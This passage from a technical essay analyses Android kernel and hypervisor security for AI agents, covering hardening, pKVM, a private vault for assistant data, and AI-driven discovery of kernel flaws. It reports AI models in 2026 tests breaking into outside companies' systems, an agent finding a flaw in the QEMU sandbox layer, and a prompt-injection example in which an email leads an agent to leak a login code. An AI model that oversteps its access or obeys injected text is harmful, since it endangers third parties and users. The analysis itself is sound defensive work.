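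| 2024 | CVE-2024-43047 | Qualcomm signal processor driver | Serbian authorities | About a month from Qualcomm's fix to Google's bulletin |
| 2024 | Three USB flaws | Kernel USB drivers | Serbian police, with Cellebrite's product | Six weeks to over three months after the attack |

### What hardening the kernel achieved

Google responded to the kernel attacks by reducing the amount of kernel code that apps could reach and by making the remaining flaws harder to exploit. The interfaces it restricted had accounted for most of the kernel flaws that apps could reach, but that doesn't show how many attacks the restrictions stopped. Some ioctl commands also remain available because the graphics drivers depend on them.

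The other defences are meant to make any remaining flaws harder to exploit. Tolvanen wrote that missing or faulty checks on the size of data had caused about 45% of Android's kernel flaws since 2014. Android 8 therefore added a check that runs whenever the kernel copies data to or from a program. Three other additions stopped the kernel from accidentally using a program's memory, made some kernel data read-only after startup, and let phones load the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory. An attacker who finds a flaw must also get around these defences, often with a second flaw.

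In *Defects-in-Depth* (2024), Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues measured how well such defences work. They collected the publicly available attacks on Android's kernel from the previous three years and broke them down into the sequences of steps each used to gain control. The defences available in Google's version of the kernel would have stopped 84.6% of these sequences.

They then examined the kernels of 994 phones and found that manufacturers had left many of those defences off. Depending on the manufacturer, the phones blocked only 28.8 to 54.6% of the sequences, leaving about three to four and a half times as many unblocked as on Google's kernel.

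This is the best evidence that hardening works and that many phone owners don't receive it. Both results come from matching known attacks with known defences, but real attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them. The 84.6% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a determined attacker. The gap between manufacturers should be more reliable, because it is based on the same attacks for every phone.

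Manufacturers could have closed much of this gap by adopting the defences already available for free in Google's kernel. A scheme for confining agents can therefore be safer on one Android phone than on another, even if both run the same version of Android and the same agent.

### The record in 2026

In March 2026, Google warned of limited, targeted attacks exploiting CVE-2026-21385, a flaw in a Qualcomm graphics component. In June, *Google Patches Android Zero-Day Under Active Exploitation* (Underhill, 2026) reported another exploited flaw, CVE-2025-48595, which let attackers gain extra privileges. Flaws in system services can also do this, so the description doesn't establish that CVE-2025-48595 is a kernel flaw.

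Google fixed 25 Android flaws in October 2026, according to Arghire's *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (2026). OffSeq's *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (2026) places them in the Framework and System components, outside the kernel. Google fixed 216 flaws in November.

Of the 216 flaws patched in November, 119 were in Android's framework, system and runtime, and the other 97 were in the kernel and in components from five chip companies (Ferris, 2026, *Android November Patches Fix 200+ Flaws, Framework RCE Tops*). The kernel and its drivers therefore made up at most 45% of the total, and probably less, because the chip companies' share includes code that doesn't run in the kernel, such as modem software.

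Google rated 23 of the 216 flaws in its November Android bulletin critical, including six in the kernel, according to The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026). Two of the six were in Bluetooth code. The worst kernel flaw could let a remote attacker gain higher privileges without any action by the user and without first getting a malicious app onto the phone. Google's ratings assume that the phone's other protections are off or that an attacker has bypassed them. As of November 4, the bulletin reported no attacks using any of the flaws.

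The notes for Android 17's second interim update, published on December 1, list another 85 flaws. The only critical one is in code that reads the packages Android uses to update parts of itself. Google again had no reports of attacks.

Android's security bulletins list flaws that Google has fixed, and better tools for finding flaws, including AI, make those lists longer. A large bulletin therefore isn't a sign that phones have become easier to attack. Unpatched phones are at greater risk after a large bulletin, though, because attackers can study the fixes to learn where the flaws were.

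Antipov (2026), in *216 дыр, из них 23 критические*, notes that Google told phone makers about the November flaws at least a month before it published the bulletin. But phone makers ship updates on their own schedules, and Google lets them deliver the fixes in two parts. A phone that shows a patch date of November 1 has the framework and system fixes but can still have all six critical kernel flaws, because only a date of November 5 or later covers the kernel and the chip companies' components.

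### Attacks that don't need the kernel

Some of the most serious recent attacks left the kernel intact. Charrier and colleagues describe one such attack, which exploits CVE-2025-48543, a flaw in the Android Runtime, which runs apps' code. An attacker who had already taken over a Chrome process could use the flaw to run code in the central system process. That process runs many of the services that apps call, so the attacker could get past many of Android's permission checks.

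Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* attributes a 2026 campaign to APT29, a hacking group tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers placed code on real and fake websites, and opening one of these pages in an outdated version of Chrome was enough to infect a phone. *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the attackers stole Chrome's cookies, saved logins and browsing history, and the phone's Wi-Fi passwords.

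Sharma describes the second flaw the attackers used, CVE-2025-27038, as a bug in Qualcomm's graphics driver. Charrier and colleagues, in a more detailed account, place it in the library outside the kernel. But ordinary apps can't read the file with the Wi-Fi passwords, so the attackers had evidently gained access well beyond the browser, perhaps with another flaw. Whichever flaws they used, they could use the stolen cookies to enter accounts where the victim was already signed in, just as an intruder could use an agent's tokens.

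### Scarcer, dearer and more targeted

Kernel attacks on ordinary users have become much less common, which supporters of Android's design can cite in its favor. In the 2010s, the Godless malware infected hundreds of thousands of phones with code based on public root tools. When Google investigated Chrysaor, an Android spyware program it linked to NSO Group, in 2017, it found fewer than three dozen infected phones among 1.4 billion. Google also described the attacks it announced in 2024 and 2025 as "limited" and "targeted."

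Prices offered for Android attacks have also risen. In 2016, Zerodium, a company that bought attack methods and sold them to governments, offered up to $200,000 for a way to take over an Android phone remotely. By September 2019 it offered up to $2.5 million, more than for an iPhone attack, if the Android attack required no action by the user and survived a restart. In 2024, Crowdfense, a similar company, offered up to $5 million for an Android attack.

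These prices are advertised maximums, not records of sales, and the later offers were for more demanding attacks. Each price also covers a whole chain of flaws, and the kernel flaw may be only one of them. Prices can rise because of demand from governments and spyware companies, not only because defences improve. Still, such a large rise makes it unlikely that Android has become easier to break into.

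For Google, Charrier and colleagues counted 17 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is public, in mobile systems in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, including those in iPhones. The rise in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean there were more attacks. Better defences can raise the count by forcing attackers to use more flaws for the same result, and several attacks in 2025 needed three or more. Researchers also recovered complete attacks more often that year, whereas earlier they had sometimes found only one flaw from a chain.

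All such counts include only attacks that somebody noticed. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's computer emergency team, points out that advanced spyware often disappears when the phone restarts and leaves few traces. The Serbian cases were discovered because activists took their phones to Amnesty. Most people who are attacked have no reason to do that.

More organizations can also afford these attacks than before. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies than to governments' own espionage groups. A police force that couldn't find a kernel flaw itself can buy a product that uses one, as Serbian police did. Attackers still choose their targets individually, but those targets include students and journalists as well as diplomats.

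The high price of exploits protects phones only against flaws that aren't yet public. Once a fix is released, attacking phones that lack it costs far less. Lecigne, in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, describes attackers, probably APT29, who used websites to exploit already patched flaws in visitors' phones between November 2023 and July 2024. According to Sharma, APT29 also used flaws in 2026 that had all been fixed before the attacks began. That campaign endangered only phones that hadn't yet received the updates, but it exposed them to attacks that had once been worth millions.

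## Whether an agent can reach a kernel flaw

The attackers who compromised Android's kernel usually started with something they had made, such as an app, a web page or a USB device. An AI agent might give them another starting point, depending on what it can request from the kernel.

### Taps compared with code

In a Computer Control session, the model behind the assistant produces only taps, swipes and text, which Google's framework passes to the target app as simulated input. The assistant's process makes system calls to do this, but its developers chose them when they wrote the software. A prompt injection can change which button the assistant presses, but it can't add a system call to the assistant's code.

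A tap can still lead to kernel activity if the target app responds by opening a file or playing a video. But the app's own code makes the system calls, as it would for a human user, so the model doesn't directly control the values passed to the kernel. Kernel attacks often depend on exact values and timing.

An agent that writes and runs code has far more control, because its programs can make any system call the device allows, with whatever values the model chooses, and can try again after a failure. If the agent is an ordinary Android app, the app's system-call filter and SELinux rules still apply to its programs. On a computer, an agent's shell commands typically run with the user's authority unless a sandbox restricts them.

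| Program | What the model or attacker supplies | Who chooses the system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant using Computer Control | Taps, swipes and text | The developers of the assistant, Android and the target apps |
| Agent running code inside an Android app | Programs | The model, within the limits on that app |
| Agent using the debugging connection | Shell commands and programs | The model, within the limits on the debugging shell |
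| Coding agent on a computer | Shell commands and programs | The model, within the user's authority and any sandbox |
| Malicious Android app | Programs | The app's developer, within the limits on that app |

A malicious app can already try to exploit the kernel without an agent's help, and an assistant that only taps the screen would add little to that risk. Kernel flaws therefore matter most for agents that run code, especially if the model is good at finding and exploiting these flaws.

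### What AI models found in 2026

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, a kind he had never found before. One had gone unnoticed for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. In April, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had gained root access on Linux and other operating systems with attacks it developed autonomously.

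OpenAI reported much larger numbers in November. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, a single run found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let a program already on the machine gain greater privileges. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, and OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) describe how the run worked:

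1. Scout agents selected the code most worth searching, about 2.8 million lines or 7% of the total.
2. Analyst agents read this code and flagged anything that looked faulty.
3. Other agents tried to reproduce the suspected flaws in isolated virtual machines, and confirmed 1,724 of them.
4. Exploit agents tried to turn the confirmed flaws into working attacks on systems with standard kernel defences switched on. They gained root with 948 of them, and more than 200 others leaked information.
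5. Agents drafted patches, and people checked each attack and patch.

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the model as unreleased. The run cost about $1.2 million in computing fees, or roughly $1,280 for each flaw that gave root. OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one such attack. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of the run, because computing fees don't include the work of the people who built the system and checked its results. But even if the true cost was several times higher, each attack cost less than the contests pay.

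The model's abilities also seem to be improving quickly. Fikar reports in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* that the model found about five times as many of these flaws as OpenAI's July model, even though developers had been patching the kernel in the meantime.

OpenAI tested these attacks on ordinary Linux systems. Phones leave out some of the Linux kernel's code and add chip makers' drivers, so the 948 flaws aren't necessarily 948 ways to root an Android phone.

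Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as the Linux kernel, and are likely to do worse on older embedded systems and other specialized software. Models might therefore miss more flaws in the chip makers' drivers, where most of Android's kernel vulnerabilities have been. But AI tools have helped find flaws in at least one driver, Intel's graphics driver for Linux.

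### How much the limits on system calls help

The OpenAI run also suggests how much it helps to restrict a program's access to the kernel. The company tried its attacks in the environment Google uses for kernelCTF, a contest that rewards people for breaking into a hardened Linux kernel. That environment exposes less of the kernel to attackers. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the 948 attacks, about 2%, gained root there.

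This is good evidence that filters like Android's help, although the contest environment isn't an Android app's sandbox and the percentage could be quite different on a phone. It also shows that filters aren't enough against a capable model. The 21 successes came from one run, while all the contest's participants combined had demonstrated 26 such attacks in 2026.

A Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail let any logged-in user of several major Linux systems gain root. Bugcrowd, a security company, reports that an AI system from another company, Theori, found the flaw in about an hour from a single prompt. Bugcrowd gave its highest risk rating to machines where several customers share a kernel and to sandboxes that run AI-written code. Systems that already blocked access to the faulty part of the kernel could install the fix on their normal schedule, and services that don't share the host's kernel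 weren't affected.

The company advised moving the riskiest workloads to small virtual machines or to gVisor, a sandbox that handles programs' system calls itself. This makes sense for coding agents, because a model that can write programs may be able to write one that exploits an unfixed flaw. An assistant that only taps the screen has less need of this protection against its own model, though it still shares a kernel with every app on the phone.

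### Faster discovery and slower repair

AI has sped up the discovery of kernel flaws. In August, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, published a chart showing how many flaws with a CVE number developers fixed in each release. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the number rose from about 500 in earlier releases to more than 1,000 in Linux 7.0 and more than 1,500 in Linux 7.2. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that security reports to the kernel's maintainers rose from two or three a week two years ago to between five and ten a day.

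As with Android's security bulletins, higher numbers don't mean that the software has become less secure. Kroah-Hartman said the chart showed fixed flaws, not new ones, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). Most of the flaws are minor or in obsolete code. Earlier this year, the kernel's developers removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an old telephone technology. This also removed any undiscovered flaws in that code.

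Kernel flaws are also being fixed faster, but the people who fix them are struggling. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that AI was behind a third to a half of the 648 patches in one cycle, mostly low-priority fixes and clean-ups. Kicinski wrote that the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed". Some AI reports describe flaws that don't exist, and ruling them out takes time.

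The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives figures for open-source software in general. By May 22, the model had found 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to developers, who had fixed 97. Some of the reports may have been too recent for a fix. Most of the possible flaws hadn't reached a developer, because checking them took so long.

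AI companies and Linux distributors have tried to fix kernel flaws faster. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme in which security engineers check AI findings before passing them to developers and help with the fixes. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws from its October run.

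AI also makes phone makers' delays in delivering fixes more dangerous, because it can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic used a model to do this with a Linux kernel flaw in under a day, for less than $2,000 in computing costs. The attack also needed a second flaw, which the model found itself. If developing an attack on a phone's kernel costs a similar amount, an owner who waits six months for an update is taking a much bigger risk than before.

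Faster discovery could eventually make phones safer if developers fix flaws before attackers find them. The fixes would reach newer phones first, and phones that no longer get updates would become easier to attack.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

In several tests during 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems. In the cases with a disclosed cause, the models already had an internet connection, so those cases are not evidence that agents can break out of whatever confines them.

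Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30. It had begun reviewing its cybersecurity tests a week earlier, after OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken into outside systems. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that one Claude model accessed a company's production database and another scanned about 9,000 targets. A third published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems.

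Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

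The models broke into other organizations' systems, but the disclosed cause of their internet access was a configuration error, not a kernel flaw. Alspach writes that they "managed to escape" from isolated environments. Anthropic's explanation suggests that "escape" is the wrong word, because the connection was already open.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. The model had been deliberately given internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

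The cause is less clear for Gemini's break-ins at three companies, which Bonggolto reported in September. Gemini guessed passwords, which doesn't require a kernel flaw, but it's unclear how it got out of its sandbox. Without a technical explanation, it would be a mistake to count this as a kernel-level escape or to assume the cause was the same as in Anthropic's tests.

The incidents are better evidence about how models behave than about kernels. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with these tendencies may use whatever access it has, including access that someone left open by mistake. However, the incidents happened in hacking tests run without the usual cyber safeguards, so they don't show how often an assistant would do the same during an ordinary task such as ordering groceries.

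The OpenAI kernel run produced stronger evidence that a model can find weaknesses in the software around it. OpenNET reports that one agent, while testing a kernel flaw, found another flaw in QEMU, the emulator that isolated the test environment. The agent included it in its report, and another agent then wrote a working attack. The agents were doing their assigned job, but their work shows that a model that can run code can attack the layer beneath the kernel as well as the kernel itself.

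### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing number is how many of the flaws from OpenAI's run exist in current Android kernels and can be triggered from an ordinary app. OpenAI has the test programs and Google has the phones, so the two companies could find out without another large search. They could also count the flaws that can be triggered from the debugging shell, and publish both totals after phone makers have shipped the fixes.

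A second study could ask current models to gain root on test phones with no outside connection. Some models would have only a Computer Control session, some would run code inside an app, and others would use the debugging shell. Half the phones would be fully updated and half six months behind on updates. The researchers would report how often each group succeeded and what each success cost.

The group limited to taps would need many trials. If a model failed in all $n$ independent trials, the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate was below about $3/n$, which is 10% for 30 trials and 1% for 300. Even a 1% success rate would be worrying across a billion phones, although the result would apply only to the models and phones in the study.

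If models running code inside an app often succeeded, such agents would need a kernel of their own, even on an updated phone. If they succeeded only on the outdated phones, faster updates would be the more urgent remedy. Even one confirmed success using only taps would undermine the main reason for treating Computer Control as safer than a shell.

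## What protection below the kernel restores

Even with faster fixes, some attackers will get into the kernel, so Google uses a hypervisor to keep the most sensitive data where the kernel can't read it. This works much better for the information an agent holds than for the actions it takes.

### How a hypervisor keeps memory from the kernel

A hypervisor lets several virtual machines, each with its own kernel, share one device. Arm processors, which nearly all phones use, give the hypervisor more privilege than any of those kernels. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, uses this privilege to protect some virtual machines from the phone's main kernel. KVM, the standard Linux hypervisor on which Google built pKVM, lacks this protection, so under KVM alone the main kernel can read everything in the virtual machines.

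The protection depends on two sets of memory tables. The kernel controls one set, which determines what memory each process can use. The hypervisor controls the other, and the processor applies both. The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* describes how pKVM uses them:

1. When the phone starts, trusted code sets up pKVM. The kernel then drops to a lower privilege level, and pKVM stops trusting it.
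2. All memory outside the hypervisor belongs to the main system at first. To start a protected virtual machine, the main kernel gives it some of this memory.
3. pKVM records the virtual machine as the new owner and blocks the main kernel's access.
4. If the main kernel tries to read that memory anyway, it gets an error, which can crash the process responsible or the kernel itself.
5. When the virtual machine shuts down, pKVM wipes the memory before returning it.

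An intruder in the kernel can rewrite the kernel's own tables, but pKVM's tables still block the access.

pKVM also has to block two ways around the tables. Some chips, such as those for graphics or networking, can read memory directly, so pKVM requires hardware that filters every such chip's access. The main kernel could also get the phone's secure firmware to read or write memory on its behalf, known as a confused deputy attack, so pKVM intercepts and checks the kernel's requests to the firmware. The Android Open Source Project's *Security* warns that if a chip maker doesn't meet pKVM's requirements, the virtual machine's memory can't be kept confidential.

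A protected virtual machine still relies on the main system for storage and communication. It copies outgoing data into shared memory, so the main kernel can read only what the virtual machine puts there. It can also encrypt what it stores. Microdroid, Google's small version of Android for these virtual machines, does this, but it can't always detect when an intruder has replaced part of the stored data with an older copy.

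### What the certificate covers

In August 2025, Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* announced that pKVM had reached Level 5 of SESIP, a standard for evaluating the security of connected devices. The levels run from self-assessment at Level 1 to rigorous evaluation at Levels 4 and 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance*. The testing company DEKRA evaluated pKVM, and TrustCB issued the certificate.

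Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in the international Common Criteria standard. It assumes skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The evaluation of whole Pixel phones running Android 16, certified in May 2026, used only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest grade, according to sec-certs' *Google Pixel Devices on Android 16*.

DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) states that the evaluation covered only software and that DEKRA and Google defined its scope together. The certificate is therefore good evidence about pKVM's code, but it doesn't show that the chips in a particular phone filter memory access correctly or that the software inside a virtual machine is sound.

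Google says it will require phone makers to use isolation technology that meets the same standard for various security operations. It also points out that many trusted execution environments in today's phones have a lower certification or none.

### The on-device AI seal

The vault that Google announced on October 7, 2026, is called on-device AI seal. It is a protected virtual machine for the data and software of AI assistants. Ang and Jiang describe some of it as working and some as planned:

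| Component | Purpose | Status in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Protected database | Stores and indexes personal data in encrypted form | Currently uses AppSearch, Android's search library |
| On-device inference | Runs AI models inside the vault | Planned, through Android's AICore service |
| AI agents | Combine the data with a model to carry out tasks | Part of the design |
| Outbound controls | Let only the final answer leave the vault | Part of the design |

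The database is the most developed part. Phone makers can replace AppSearch with their own database. An intruder who copies the encrypted files from storage can't read them, but a database alone protects data only until an assistant needs it. If the model runs in the main system, the relevant emails and calendar entries have to leave the database before the model can use them.

Running the model in a protected virtual machine would solve this, but may take considerable work. *AnBridge* (Farina, Della Corte et al.) notes that code in such a machine has to follow a new programming model, which makes it harder to move existing AI software there.

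Several services are meant to share one vault to save memory and battery. Internal access controls limit what each service can use, so an agent could query the database without getting all of it. These controls depend on software inside the virtual machine, which gives the vault a weakness similar to the app sandbox's. An agent that ran code there and compromised the virtual machine's kernel could bypass the controls, even if pKVM kept the main system out.

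The outbound controls have a harder task than the hypervisor, which only has to track who owns each piece of memory, because they have to check whether an answer is the one the user wanted. For example, the database might contain a stranger's email with an instruction to add the user's latest login code to every summary. If the agent follows that instruction, its summary will include the code, and hardware isolation can't detect that the code doesn't belong there.

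In its account of Gemini's security on Android, Google says it uses protected virtual machines, among other technologies, to safeguard background data for AI features such as Magic Cue, which offers suggestions without being asked. It describes different safeguards, such as user confirmation and the live view, for when Gemini operates apps.

Independent developers can't simply put their agents in a protected virtual machine. According to the Android Open Source Project, only apps signed with the phone's platform key can request permission to create one, and the virtual machine's operating system needs a signature from Google or the device maker.

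### Summarizing the schedule on a compromised phone

Ang and Jiang give the example of an assistant that summarizes the user's schedule entirely inside the vault. Suppose the planned components are finished and pKVM is sound, but an intruder controls the phone's main kernel:

1. The user asks aloud what is on tomorrow. The main system runs the microphone, so the intruder can record the question, change it or make one up.
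2. The main system passes the question to the vault. Normally only one Android service can open a channel to a protected virtual machine, but the main system enforces that rule, so the intruder can open a channel too.
3. The agent looks up tomorrow's events and the emails related to them. The intruder can't read the memory in which this happens.
4. The model writes a summary, which lists a dentist's appointment at 9:00, a meeting with a lawyer at 11:00 and a school play at 18:00. The emails about the legal case stay in the vault.
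5. The outbound controls release the summary and nothing else.
6. The main system shows the summary on the screen. The intruder can read it, or move the lawyer to 14:00 before the user sees it.

The intruder gets a three-line summary instead of the whole database, which is a real improvement. But the intruder can also send requests in the user's name, and enough summaries would reveal much of what the vault holds. The vault could make this harder by limiting the number of requests or by requiring a PIN that the secure hardware checks.

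The vault also protects only its own copy of the data. The lawyer's emails are probably also in the email app's private folder, where the main kernel can read them. In that case the vault hides the connections the assistant has made between emails, contacts and events, but not the emails themselves. To protect the emails, the email app would have to keep them in a protected virtual machine too, and the intruder could still read them when the app showed them on the screen.

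The intruder can also prevent the user from getting an answer at all. pKVM leaves processor scheduling to the main kernel, which keeps the hypervisor small. The Android Open Source Project acknowledges that a malicious kernel can therefore keep the virtual machine from ever running.

### Taps, screens and consent

The vault helps less when the user wants the agent to act. If the user asks an agent in the vault to move a dentist's appointment, the agent can choose the right action in private. But the calendar app runs on the main system, which delivers the agent's taps and draws the app's screen. The intruder can drop a tap, redirect it or send the agent a false picture of the result. Computer Control's virtual display doesn't change this, because it is a screen that the main system provides, not a virtual machine.

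User consent has the same weakness. The main system draws the dialog and reports the user's answer, so the intruder can ask the user about the dentist and pass on the "yes" as approval for something else.

An agent could avoid part of the problem by contacting the online calendar directly, over an encrypted connection and with a login token that never leaves the vault. The intruder could then block the request but not alter it. The calendar service still couldn't verify that the user had asked for the change. Protected Confirmation, which lets secure hardware take over the screen, would provide that verification for important actions. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) still lists the feature.

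Attackers can sometimes tamper with an assistant's voice input without compromising the kernel. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) reports a flaw in Meta's Muse assistant on the Mac. Malware with only the logged-in user's privileges could reroute dictation, insert instructions and steal the assistant's session token. A vault could have protected the token, but the dictation would still have started outside it.

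Anything on the screen is also outside the vault. In November, Signal began blocking screenshots by default on Android and iOS to limit AI access to private chats, according to The Hacker News' *Signal Blocks AI Agents From Reading Private Chats via Screenshots* (2026). Signal warned that the protection was incomplete. Android enforces this kind of block itself, so the block can stop an agent that follows the system's rules but not an intruder who controls the kernel.

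### Separate machines for agents on computers

On a computer, the more pressing danger is often the agent itself, because it can run code that attacks the kernel. Running the agent in an ordinary virtual machine limits this danger. If a coding agent compromises the kernel there, it controls only that virtual machine and needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the emulated hardware, to reach the user's files. This second barrier can fail too, as one of OpenAI's agents found such a flaw in QEMU.

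An ordinary virtual machine doesn't protect the agent from the host computer, though, because anyone who controls the host's kernel can read the agent's memory and credentials. Some Intel and AMD processors support confidential virtual machines, the nearest equivalent to Android's protected virtual machines. According to the Linux kernel documentation, these have more protection from the host for their memory and processor state.

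The user can also run the agent on a remote machine. Google (2024) described an early version of this idea for phones as "a virtual smartphone in the sky", a sealed part of its cloud where not even Google could read the data. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) announced a lasting memory for Google's current system, which would let an assistant keep its context across a user's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this memory as planned.

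A compromised phone couldn't read data that stayed on such a server, but the user would have to trust the server's hardware and the company that runs it. The user's questions and the answers would still pass through the phone. Erica Portnoy and Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubt that secure hardware can reconcile AI with private messaging. They point out in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026) that secure messengers assume a conversation is private to its participants.

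A separate device, such as a second phone or a spare laptop, gives the strongest separation, since the two devices share no kernel, hypervisor or memory. But every kind of separation costs the agent some access to the user's apps:

| Where the agent runs | If the agent breaks its own kernel | If an intruder controls the user's main kernel | Access to the user's apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | The hypervisor still protects the main system | The agent's data is exposed | Only apps installed in it and files the user shares |
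| Remote machine | The user's device stays separate | Data kept on the server stays secret, but requests and answers don't | Mostly online accounts |
| Separate device | The user's main device stays separate | Data kept on the other device stays secret | Only apps and accounts set up there |

A coding agent loses fairly little, because it mainly needs a copy of one project and the tools to test it. A personal assistant loses much more, including access to any banking app that ties its login to a key in the phone's hardware.

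Users can restore the lost access by signing the agent in to their accounts, but then the separation no longer protects those accounts. An agent on a spare phone that is signed in to the user's main email can delete messages as easily as an agent on the user's own phone. A separate account with limited powers, such as a prepaid card for shopping, avoids this but takes more setup.

### Flaws below the kernel

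Hypervisors have flaws too. In its December 2025 bulletin, four months after Google announced pKVM's certification, the Android Open Source Project (2025) listed fixes for three critical flaws in pKVM and one in the code for the hardware that filters other chips' access to memory. The most serious flaw in that part of the bulletin could let a program already on the phone gain greater privileges. A certificate shows that capable testers examined the code, but they may still have missed flaws.

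pKVM's fixes reach phones by the same route as the kernel's, since Google ships both in one file. This keeps them compatible, but a phone maker that delays its kernel updates leaves the hypervisor unpatched for just as long.

Secure hardware has a mixed record too. In March 2026, Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones* reported a flaw affecting millions of phones with MediaTek chips. Early accounts attributed the flaw to software from the security company Trustonic. Trustonic replied that it could affect several security systems on those chips. MediaTek had issued a fix in January, but it was unclear which phones had been vulnerable.

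Researchers have also broken confidential virtual machines on servers. One attack, Heckler (cited in *Aster*, 2024), used malicious interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with something else. pKVM also lets the untrusted main kernel handle interrupts. Google says it has taken care that a malicious kernel can use them only to disrupt a virtual machine. Heckler didn't target pKVM, but it is a reason to test that claim.

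Supporters of hypervisors reply that a small trusted base fails less often than a large one. The Android Open Source Project puts the privileged part of pKVM at about 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for the Linux kernel. If both had the same number of flaws per line, pKVM would have one for every 2,000 in the kernel. Phones don't run all of Linux's code, and a line of hypervisor code may be harder to get right, so the real advantage is probably smaller, though still large. An intruder who already controls the kernel also needs a second flaw to read the vault.

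The 10,000-line count also excludes code that pKVM depends on, such as the startup code and the secure firmware. Chip makers can add their own modules to pKVM, for example to control the hardware that filters memory access, and these run with the hypervisor's privileges. Chip makers' drivers have a poor record, so these modules deserve suspicion. Google tries to keep them small by leaving tasks such as power management to the main kernel.

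*Bringing Confidential Computing to Android*, by Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, analyzes Android's virtualization framework, which relies on a trusted hypervisor. An earlier version of the work proposed reducing that trust with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a processor feature that can keep a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor as well. A small piece of firmware would then have to enforce the separation, so its flaws would matter instead of the hypervisor's.

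The best argument for a small hypervisor may be that people can check all of it. OpenAI's agents searched far more than 10,000 lines of Linux in a single run, so both Google and attackers should be able to afford a search of a hypervisor that size. Google also supports academic work that aims to prove mathematically that the finished pKVM program keeps virtual machines apart. Such a proof would rule out whole classes of flaws in the hypervisor, but each module from a chip maker would need its own proof.
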